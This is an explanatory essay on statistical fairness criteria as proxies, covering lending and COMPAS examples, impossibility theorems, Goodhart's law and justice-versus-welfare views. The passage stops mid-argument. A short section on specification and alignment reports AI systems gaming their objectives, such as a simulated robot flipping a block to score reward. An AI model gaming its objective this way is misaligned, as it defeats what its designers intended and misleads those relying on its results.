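# Statistical fairness criteria as proxies for what designers intend, and what happens when they are optimised

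## Fairness criteria, proxies and Goodhart's law

A statistical fairness criterion is a condition on how a decision system's results compare across groups of people, usually groups that differ by race or sex. The simplest example requires a bank to approve the same share of loan applicants from each group. Researchers have proposed many such criteria for systems that learn from past records, because they worry that these systems can harm groups that already fare badly. People who adopt a criterion generally want just treatment or a better life for the group in question. Researchers disagree about whether optimising a system to satisfy the criterion achieves this.

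### Scores and thresholds

Most of the systems in this literature work in two steps. In lending, for example, a statistical model takes what a bank knows about an applicant, such as income and past payments, and produces a score. The higher the score, the more likely the applicant is to repay. A rule then approves or rejects the applicant by comparing the score with a threshold. If the bank raises the threshold, it lends to fewer people who will default but turns away more people who would have repaid.

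A bank that cares only about profit has an obvious place to put the threshold. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, write the expected return on a loan to someone with score x as

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

where ρ(x) is the probability that a person with that score repays, u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋ is the loss on a default, entered as a negative number. Lending pays whenever u(x) is above zero. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, the bank breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, and it should lend to everyone above that point, whichever group they belong to. This is the unconstrained policy, the rule that maximises the institution's own utility with no fairness condition attached.

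### Three criteria and one table

In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply to the bank. Group A is the protected group, the disadvantaged one that the criterion is meant to help.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 40 | 80 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 30 | 60 |
| Would default | 60 | 20 |
| Would default, and the bank approves | 6 | 4 |

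In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves.

**Demographic parity** holds when the two groups have equal selection rates, the selection rate being the share of a group that gets the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank approves 36 people in group A and 64 in group B, so the approval rates are 36% and 64% and the bank does not meet demographic parity. US employment regulators use a looser test, the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) treats demographic parity as a stronger version of that rule. The invented bank would fail the looser test too, since 36 is about 56% of 64.

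**Equal opportunity** looks only at the people who would repay. It holds when the bank approves the same share of them in each group, a share known as the true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the bank passes, with 30 out of 40 in group A and 60 out of 80 in group B, or 75% in both.

**Equalized odds** adds a condition on the people who would default. The share of them that the bank approves by mistake, the false positive rate, must also be equal:

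P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank approves 6 of the 60 defaulters in group A (10%) and 4 of the 20 in group B (20%), so equalized odds fails even though equal opportunity holds.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the last two criteria because they thought demographic parity had two serious flaws. First, a bank could choose borrowers carefully in group B and more or less at random in group A, and still satisfy parity by approving the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally if the bank has little data on group A. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 40 people in group A and 80 in group B, which violates parity but satisfies both of the other criteria. If the bank instead raised group A's approvals to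 64, at least 24 of those borrowers would default, because only 40 people in the group would repay.

The newer criteria have their own weakness because they depend on Y. A real bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and its records on borrowers may be skewed. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, give the example of clerks who are more lenient with men than with women about repayment deadlines. The data would then show more late payments by women, and a system could satisfy equalized odds on that data while treating women worse.

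### Why someone has to choose

It would be convenient to impose every reasonable criterion at once, but in general this is impossible. The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating carried the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are calibrated, meaning that among people with a given score the share who turn out positive matches the score in each group. They proved that calibrated scores can also have equal averages across groups, both among people who turn out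 positive and among those who do not, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of the group that turns out positive). Coming close to all of these conditions requires coming close to one of the two exceptions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions through an identity that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate p, the share of positive predictions that prove right (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR):

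FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If p differs between two groups and PPV does not, the error rates cannot both match. Suppose that, in both groups, the invented bank kept its true positive rate at 75% and five in six approved applicants repaid. Its false positive rate would be 10% in group A and 60% in group B. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about their figures. No adjustment of the tool could have satisfied both while those rates differed and prediction stayed imperfect.

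### From metric to constraint

An auditor who computes the approval rates in the table is using demographic parity as a fairness metric. Demographic parity becomes a fairness constraint when someone optimises the system to satisfy it. Weerts and colleagues stress this distinction because an argument for measuring a quantity may not justify enforcing it.

In the lending model of Liu and colleagues the bank still maximises its utility U, but only over policies that meet the criterion:

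maximise U(policy), subject to selection rate of A = selection rate of B

To solve this, the bank considers each possible common selection rate. At any given rate, it does best by approving the highest-scoring applicants in each group, so each group has its own threshold. If scores in group A run lower, group A's threshold falls below the break-even point and group B's rises above it, so the bank makes some losing loans in group A and passes up some profitable ones in group B. The bank chooses the rate that maximises its own profit, without counting how the loans affect borrowers. With groups of equal size, this is the rate at which the loss on one more loan in group A would equal the gain on one more in group B.

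Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using a different threshold for each group may also face legal challenge, but this is the standard way for a bank to adjust decisions after training a model. Hardt and colleagues' method leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for the decision rule with the smallest expected loss that satisfies the fairness criterion. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group. Equalized odds can require the bank to decide some cases at random, because one threshold per group will not always match both the true positive and false positive rates across groups.

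Agarwal and colleagues put the constraint into training instead. Their method searches for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy a set of inequalities, each of which can allow some slack. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, describes a version in the software toolkit AIF360, where the user sets a bound and the gap between two groups can be at most twice that bound. The limit is twice the bound because the constraint compares each group's rate with the overall rate, and one group can be above it while the other is below.

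A softer alternative is to charge the system for inequality:

maximise U(policy) − λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|

The weight λ sets how heavily the gap is penalised. When λ is zero, the bank follows the unconstrained policy, and a large λ nearly closes the gap. The constrained and penalised forms are closely related. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues enforces its constraints through penalties. It trains a classifier under the current weights, raises the weight on any constraint the classifier violates, and repeats, ending with a random mixture of the classifiers it has trained. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty version of their lending problem and found qualitatively the same results as with exact equality.

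### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. A fairness criterion is a proxy if the people who adopt it want some further result, the designer's intent. For example, they may want group A to have sounder finances and take equal approval rates as a sign of this. Lending involves other proxies, such as credit scores, which stand in for the ability to repay. A flaw in one of those is a different problem from a flaw in the fairness criterion.

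The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures that central banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

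In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, rather than a theory. He also offered reasons why it so often holds. People subject to a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

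The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) points out. Her sentence covers any measure, whereas Goodhart was talking about a correlation that policymakers had observed and then tried to exploit. Neither formulation entails that the outcome people wanted gets worse, because a measure used as a target can stop being informative without doing further damage.

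A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to a goal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define it as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the two, and distinguish four kinds by their mechanism. They add that the danger grows with the amount of optimisation, which is why they think it is especially pressing for artificial intelligence.

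### Specification and alignment

In machine learning, the corresponding problem is called specification, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. Designers mostly do this by writing an objective function, a formula whose value the training process lowers or raises. The paper distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer really wants) from the design specification (the formula that goes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). For the bank, the ideal specification might be that group A prospers, while the design specification is to maximise profit subject to equal approval rates, and the revealed specification is the loans the system then makes.

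Their examples include a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. Engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it learned to rate applicants by their resemblance to past hires, and it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over instead of stacking it. They warn that a stronger learning algorithm may find such a solution where a weaker one would not. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they act in, argues more generally that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

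Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and specification is one part of it. Designers can specify a goal without writing a formula by hand. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) groups reward functions with written constitutional principles and learned models of human preferences, and argues that optimising towards any of these cannot by itself produce robust alignment.

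### Three views of what a criterion is for

On one view, a fairness criterion states what an institution owes the people it decides about, so meeting it is part of treating them justly, whatever happens to them later. Others treat the criterion as a proxy for the protected group's welfare and judge it by its results. Liu and colleagues take this approach, and found that enforcing a criterion can lower the group's average credit score in their lending model. Weerts and colleagues argue that a criterion may be a useful measure of how a system treats different groups and still be a poor target, because a system can satisfy it without producing the fair distribution it was meant to bring about.

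## The view that a fairness criterion states what people are owed

People who see a fairness criterion as a matter of justice think that a bank that forecasts how its loans will affect group A's finances over the next five years must still justify how it treats the people who apply today, and that it can't do so with the forecast. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that "justice consists in giving a person his due", and distinguished cases where a person's due depends on how others fare from cases where it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses this distinction to sort complaints about algorithms. A defendant can object that a risk tool is inaccurate without mentioning anyone else, but if she objects that it makes more mistakes about people like her, she is making a comparison. Statistical criteria express comparative complaints like this one.

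In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) gives one reason to keep such complaints apart from group welfare. She is replying to Aziz Huq, who would judge a criminal risk tool by whether it does a racial minority as a whole more good than harm. Much violent crime happens within racial groups, so a tool that wrongly detains some black defendants might still protect other black people. Hellman imagines an exam on which 22 of 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of 66 well-prepared women. The bad grades help unskilled men who never sat the exam, because they face less competition for jobs. She argues that if the exam is unfair to the men who took it, this benefit to other men does not make it fair.

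A policy that raises a group's average credit score can still harm some of its members, and a person whom the bank wrongly refuses gains nothing from a neighbour's better score. Someone who thinks a fairness criterion states what people are owed can still care about consequences, and may decide that meeting the criterion does too much harm in a particular case. But they would see a fall in group A's average credit score as a harmful effect of fair treatment, whereas someone who adopted the criterion to raise that score would conclude that it had failed.

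### Where the gap between groups comes from

Most arguments for particular criteria draw on egalitarianism, the family of theories according to which people are equals and inequalities between them need a justification. Weerts and colleagues distinguish formal from substantive versions of equal opportunity. In the formal version, positions are open to everyone and applicants are judged only on relevant attributes. Substantive versions also require that people have a real chance to acquire those attributes. John Rawls held that people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects, whatever their family background. Luck egalitarians accept an inequality only if it results from people's own choices.

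Applying any of this to an employer requires knowing why the groups differ. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) divide the path to a decision into four stages. They extend a scheme by Friedler and colleagues that did not separate innate potential from the abilities a person ends up with. The table applies the stages to hiring a salesperson and includes Weerts and colleagues' term for the last gap.

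| Stage | In hiring | What can separate the groups before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Innate potential | An inborn talent for selling | Life's bias: unequal schools, family money, access to unpaid internships |
| Actual characteristics | How well the person can sell today | Measurement bias: CVs or test scores that understate one group's ability |
| Measured data | The CV, test scores, interview notes | Technical bias: a model that predicts less well for one group |
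| Decisions | Who gets the job | |

An employer sees only the measured data. Weerts and colleagues stress that the data alone cannot show why the groups differ, so somebody has to find out what caused the differences and then judge whether those causes were just.

### What demographic parity assumes

In the simplest case, two groups sell equally well but group A scores lower on the test. The test has created the difference, and selecting both groups at equal rates corrects for it. Both assumptions are necessary. If the test understates group A's ability but group A also sells less well on average, equal rates overcorrect.

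If the test is instead accurate and group A really does sell less well because its members went to worse schools, Friedler and colleagues' reasoning would not support parity, since the groups' actual abilities differ. Hertweck and colleagues reply that measurement bias was objectionable because it disadvantaged candidates for something outside their control. Candidates don't control which schools they were born near either, so the same reason supports a correction here. Hertweck and colleagues borrow a lending example from Reuben Binns, in which women default more often because more of them are single parents. A bank could measure this difference perfectly and still pass on the effects of an unjust social structure.

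Some differences in upbringing may be just, however. If parents do no wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, and the habit is more common in one culture than another, then on some theories the resulting gap in test scores is nobody's injustice. A luck egalitarian would disagree, because children do not choose their parents. With this qualification the rule becomes:

equal innate potential AND (measurement bias OR unjust life's bias) → demographic parity

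Hertweck and colleagues first consider this as a two-way rule, under which parity is the right demand if and only if the rule's conditions hold. They reject it with a counterexample in each direction. In one, parity seems right although nobody has suffered an injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save more people per flight in a dense city, where the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where the green group lives. A system that maximises lives saved might leave a green resident with a tenth of an orange resident's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think the green group has a claim to an equal chance, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody loses that claim by living in a suburb. They would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number saved, and they admit that this example is less robust than their other one. It still illustrates well how people might want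 a criterion met for its own sake, since meeting this one would mean fewer survivors.

It is harder to say why a particular employer should make up for bad schools it did not run. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a correction made only when people apply for a job would do much for substantive equality. Hellman's idea of compounding injustice offers a partial answer. Suppose victims of child abuse reoffend more often, and a parole board therefore keeps them in prison longer. The prediction may be accurate, but the board is using a wrong that someone did to the prisoner as a reason to treat him worse. This gives an institution a reason to hesitate before relying on such data, but it does not show that selection rates must be equal.

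### What equalized odds assumes

Under demographic parity, groups have equal claims to loans on average, regardless of who would repay. Under equalized odds, a person's claim to a loan may depend on whether they would repay, but not on their group. This makes sense if the bank's repayment records are accurate and the bank may justly act on people's ability to repay. The second condition holds if differences in ability arose justly, or if a bank owes its applicants only formal equality of opportunity.

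Given those assumptions, the clearest violation is a model that works less well for one group. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a disease that presents differently in men and women, so the usual health indicators reliably identify sick women but miss many sick men. People with the same condition then get different treatment, though nothing about the condition justifies the difference.

The argument needs another premise when base rates differ, because a model can then produce unequal error rates even if it is equally accurate for both groups. If women default more often because of past injustice, a bank that wants to equalise the odds must usually lend to them more leniently. According to Weerts and colleagues, this weighs the same mistake differently depending on the borrower's sex. They think a substantive egalitarian could defend the difference by arguing that people already harmed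 by injustice have reason to reject a system that reproduces it.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a more general principle. People who are equal in whatever features justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, regardless of group. If J stands for the justifying features, U for the advantage at stake and G for the group, this can be written as

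E[U | J = j, G = A] = E[U | J = j, G = B], for every j

*Fair equality of chances*, a poster on the theory, derives familiar criteria from it. If J is whether the person would repay and U is the loan, the result is equalized odds. If J is the bank's decision and U is repayment, the result is equal predictive value, the property that Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. If U is the loan and nothing about the applicants justifies unequal chances, J is the same for everyone and the result is demographic parity. The formula also helps with a difficulty for the whole view, that claims of justice belong to individuals while the criteria constrain group averages. A rejected applicant cannot show that equal rates would have got her a loan, but she can complain that her chances were worse than those of a similar person in the other group.

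### The dispute over error rates

The COMPAS tool is the main test case for this last complaint, because its false positive rate (here, the share rated high-risk among defendants who were not arrested again) was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white ones.

Hellman thinks error rates bear on fairness in a way that predictive value does not. If predictive value is equal across groups, a judge knows how much to believe a score, but what to do depends on how bad a mistake would be. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has rabies and still give the injections, because a missed case is fatal. Courts also weigh errors when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. If they required it for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for black defendants, the discrimination would be obvious. In her view, a difference between groups in the balance of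 false positives and false negatives can reflect the same discrimination.

Hellman stops short of calling unequal error rates unfair in themselves, because the balance of errors also depends on who is in the group. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, one would expect the court to release far more people for each one it detained than if the police had arrested people on strong evidence, even if the court weighed its mistakes in the same way. She therefore treats a disparity as a sign that something may be wrong, which gives officials a reason to check the data for bias and ask whether they are compounding an injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King also treat such a disparity as prima facie evidence, but of unequal care for the two groups.

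Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair. In his main example, a teacher marks two sections of a class with the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the Bs given are correct. Two of the 20 students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, as do four of the 10 in section 2, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in section 2 put him at greater risk. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there, and therefore no complaint about his section.

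In place of equal error rates, Long wants decision thresholds that give proper weight to each person's interests. In a simple version of his model, where correct decisions cost nothing, a court should detain a defendant only if the probability of rearrest is above

p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

where c₁ is the cost of wrongly detaining someone and c₂ the cost of wrongly releasing someone. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. If detention does more damage to black defendants and their families, so that the ratio for them is nine to one, their threshold rises to 90%. Long accepts group-specific thresholds of this kind. He rejects those that exist only to offset a difference in base rates, and points out that they can hurt the group they seem to protect. If a city gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for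 black recipients and fewer of them would get the money.

The cash example shows that nobody should equalise false positive rates without asking whether a false positive is a burden or a benefit. Filbert's case is less decisive. If the teacher had been equally likely to misjudge every paper that deserved an A, about the same share of those papers would have received a B in each section. The gap between 10% and 40% suggests that the good papers in section 2 looked weaker on the rubric. In a small class this may be chance, but in lending it may have a social cause. Poor people who would repay have trouble showing it, because they live in the same neighbourhoods and have the same thin records as people who would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Long measures an applicant's risk of being misjudged given what the bank can see,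 whereas a defender of equalized odds measures it given whether the applicant would actually repay. On the second measure, a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood does face a higher risk.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses one example to argue against nearly all the criteria. People receive coins labelled with their true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to two rooms. Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, and room B has 10 with 60% and 10 with 40%. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for anyone above 50%. Half the coins in each room are expected to land heads, yet the false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the selection rates are 60% and 50%. Nothing about this is unfair to anyone because of their room, so Hedden concludes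 that none of the criteria except calibration is necessary for fairness.

The argument works against anyone who thinks a criterion is always binding. It has little force against Hertweck and colleagues, because the example lacks the conditions they say make parity a duty. The coins have accurate labels, and no injustice connects a person's room with their coin. Hedden agrees that the example is unrealistic and that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness in real cases.

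*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) also rests procedural fairness on predictive value. It makes equal predictive values the only procedural test and handles distributive justice separately. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. Hellman and Long reach different conclusions about error rates, but both want mistakes weighed properly for each group, and both allow that a disparity can point to a deeper problem. The evidence for making equal error rates an absolute duty is weak, but an institution that finds a large gap owes an explanation of it.

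### Auditing, paternalism and self-interest

Even someone unsure about the philosophy might prefer a criterion to a welfare forecast, because an auditor can check it without predicting anyone's future. Hedden notes that checking statistical criteria requires only an algorithm's predictions and the actual results, which helps when the algorithm is secret. Demographic parity requires only a list of decisions and group memberships. Equalized odds is harder to audit, since nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A welfare audit would have to compare borrowers' later lives with the lives they would have led without the loan. But a criterion that is easy to check can also mislead. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that as a test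 it will often flag the wrong practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny.

A welfare standard can also lead an institution to refuse people for their own good. Hertweck and colleagues observe that attending a university that is too demanding may harm a student. If a university admitted fewer people from group A for this reason, it would be making a choice that adults normally make for themselves. Under demographic parity it could still reject weak candidates, but it could not admit group A's applicants at a lower rate than group B's on the ground that rejection was good for them. This argument is strongest when applicants understand the risk. A bank often knows more than a borrower about her chance of default, and in that case it should at least tell her what it knows.

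The party making the forecast may also have a stake in the answer. Under a parity constraint, a bank makes some loans in group A that lose money, so it would profit from a finding that those loans hurt the borrowers, and it holds most of the data. A fixed criterion leaves the bank less room to argue. Discretion has also caused problems in courts. Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that judges overrode bail recommendations more often for black defendants, imposing cash bail that the risk tool had not recommended.

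Fairness criteria differ in how much they restrain an institution. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from profit maximisation. This objection is serious for calibration, which a bank with good scores can satisfy while maximising profit. It is weaker against demographic parity, which can force the bank to give up some profit, although the bank still chooses whom to approve within each group.

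### When a positive decision helps only if it is correct

Medical treatment is a hard test for the view, because nobody has an interest in receiving a treatment they do not need. Hertweck and colleagues' other counterexample concerns a severe disorder that begins before birth. Everyone starts with the same inborn risk, but pollution from factories raises it, and discrimination has forced more of the green group to live near them. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with monthly migraines, which are much better than the disorder. Doctors can predict perfectly who will need the therapy.

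Suppose each group has 100 pregnancies, and 20 green children and 10 orange children would develop the disorder. The perfect predictor selects 20% of the green group and 10% of the orange group. Groups with equal potential have become unequal through injustice, so the rule for demographic parity applies. To satisfy it, doctors would have to leave 10 green children untreated, treat 10 healthy orange children and give them migraines, or combine the two. Any departure from the perfect predictor harms some children and benefits none. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that no individual has even a weak claim to equal rates here, which is hard to dispute.

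A defender can reply that this refutes one criterion, but not the idea that a criterion can state what people are owed. On Loi and colleagues' principle, the feature that justifies unequal treatment is whether the child would develop the disorder. Children who would develop it should have equal prospects of treatment, and those who would not should have equal prospects of avoiding treatment. The perfect predictor meets both conditions, and it satisfies equalized odds. The green group's real grievance is about the factories and the discrimination, and equal treatment rates would address neither.

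After this reply, the defender can no longer say what people are owed without knowing what is good for them. Weerts and colleagues build this into the scheme by adding a stage for the benefit or harm that a decision brings. The problem is small in medicine, where no informed patient would want a useless treatment with bad side effects. It is larger in lending, where default also hurts the borrower. If only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, demographic parity loses much of its support, and the bank is again judging what is good for its applicants, which the argument from paternalism was meant to prevent. A defender could make the claim depend on what applicants would choose if they knew what the bank knows, since some people with a 60% chance of repaying would still want the loan.

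## The view that a fairness criterion is a stand-in for people's welfare

Whether someone with a 60% chance of repaying should get a loan depends partly on what the loan would do for her. People who see a fairness criterion as a stand-in for welfare hold that only such effects matter, so equal approval rates are worth enforcing only if they make people's lives better, above all in group A. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistics are usually only loosely connected to how people fare. If so, a designer who cares about those outcomes should make them the objective. Much of the work on this view examines who gains and who loses from a single round of decisions.

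### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the costs and benefits of each decision. Suppose a court is deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detention has a cost, c, and if the defendant would otherwise commit a violent crime, it also has a benefit, b. With a probability r of such a crime, the expected gain from detention is

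r × b − c

so the court should detain anyone whose risk is above c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50% for every defendant.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that when costs and benefits stay within communities and are about equal for everyone, the decision threshold that maximises total welfare also maximises the welfare of each community, so it does not help society as a whole at a minority's expense. For example, most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the benefits of detaining a dangerous person go mostly to that person's own community. Similarly, a borrower gets the benefit of a loan and bears much of the cost of a default.

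A parity constraint can hurt both groups. Suppose detaining someone does 1 unit of harm and preventing a crime does 2 units of good, so that detention is worthwhile when the risk of a crime is above 50%. Suppose also that more people in group A are above this threshold. To equalise detention rates, the court might release people in group A with a 60% risk and detain people in group B with a 40% risk. Each such release leaves group A worse off by 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2, and each such detention leaves group B worse off by 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) concludes that enforcing the usual definitions of fairness typically leads to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another available policy would be better on every count.

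The same reasoning supports using protected attributes to make predictions. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, especially women, with no loss of public safety.

Corbett-Davies and Goel list several exceptions to the single threshold. Detention may do more harm to some defendants than to others, a lender may not have enough money for every qualified applicant, and a decision about one person may affect others, as when students benefit from a diverse class. A bank's most profitable threshold may also differ from the best one for society. These exceptions are common enough that different thresholds for different groups could often raise welfare, but Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a parity criterion doesn't help determine what those thresholds should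 be.

### The welfare weights inside a constraint

Economists often describe social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where wᵢ is the importance society gives to person i. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight, while a rule associated with Rawls puts all the weight on the worst-off person. A planner normally chooses the weights first and then decides who should get a scarce good. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, start from the decisions instead and show that for any set of decisions a classifier makes, there are weights that would have led a planner with a limited budget to make the same ones.

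Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a version of this view for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a place on a training course costs $1,000 and would raise one applicant's earnings by $2,000 and another's by $4,000. If the organisers admit the first applicant and reject the second, they are treating an extra dollar as worth at least 50 cents when it goes to the first applicant and at most 25 cents when it goes to the second.

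A parity constraint has weights of this kind too. Take the bank that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that a loan with repayment probability ρ has an expected profit of 5ρ − 4. Suppose the groups are equal in size and demographic parity lowers group A's threshold from 80% to 70%. The last loan in group A then loses 0.5, so the last loan in group B must earn 0.5, which puts group B's threshold at 90%. An unconstrained bank would make exactly the same loans if it maximised

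profit + 0.5 × (loans to group A) − 0.5 × (loans to group B)

*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result that maximising profit under exact or approximate demographic parity is equivalent to balancing profit against a welfare score. This score is never negative for the disadvantaged group and never positive for the advantaged one. The smaller the gap the constraint allows between the groups, the more weight the welfare score gets.

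Few people would defend this formula as a welfare policy. It treats every loan to group B as a social loss, and it counts a loan to group A as an equal gain whether the borrower repays or defaults. The figure of 0.5 depends on the bank's profits and the spread of scores, not on an assessment of what a loan is worth to group A. Under equal opportunity, the bonus would grow with the applicant's chance of repaying, which is closer to the borrower's interests but still leaves out the harm of a default. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) makes the assumption explicit by writing the usual metrics as average utilities. The selection rate, for example, is the average utility of people who get 1 from any approval and 0 from any refusal.

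### Tightening a constraint step by step

Hidden weights do not have to harm anyone, so Hu and Chen also look at what happens to each group as a constraint gets stricter. They use a support vector machine, a classifier that separates positive from negative cases with a straight boundary. It seeks a wide margin around the boundary and pays a penalty for cases that fall on the wrong side of the margin. Their fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

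|average of (z − z̄) × (signed distance from the boundary)| ≤ ε

Here z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and z̄ is its average. A smaller ε makes the constraint stricter. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the positive label.

This classifier gives each person a multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. The multiplier is zero for people classified correctly and outside the margin, and in Hu and Chen's scheme it is at the maximum for people the classifier gets wrong. People on the margin have values in between. As ε falls, the multipliers change linearly until one of them reaches zero or the maximum. Until then, the classifier's loss rises but nobody's label changes, so neither group gains anything.

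When a multiplier reaches the end of its range, tightening the constraint can turn someone's positive label negative, whether or not the positive label was correct. That person's group then loses a positive label, the other group gains none, and the classifier's loss is higher. Both groups and the institution therefore do at least as well under the looser constraint, and several such steps can leave both groups worse off. Hu and Chen ran the analysis on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. The constraint began to affect the classifier at an ε of about 0.175. As it tightened, the groups' shares of positive labels did not move steadily in one direction, and some strict settings were Pareto dominated by looser ones.

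This shows that a stricter constraint can fail to make people better off, but not how often this happens. The covariance constraint is also only an approximation to parity, chosen because it is easy to optimise, so tightening it may not bring the groups' rates closer together.

### When the regulator is wrong about what people want

Constraints do better in a model where the bank can set a different threshold for each group. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes a regulator who wants two groups of applicants to have equal average welfare but has to assume what a loan is worth to each person. If the regulator assumes that every loan is worth the same to whoever gets it, the resulting constraint is demographic parity. If it assumes that only borrowers who repay benefit, the constraint is equal opportunity, after some rescaling.

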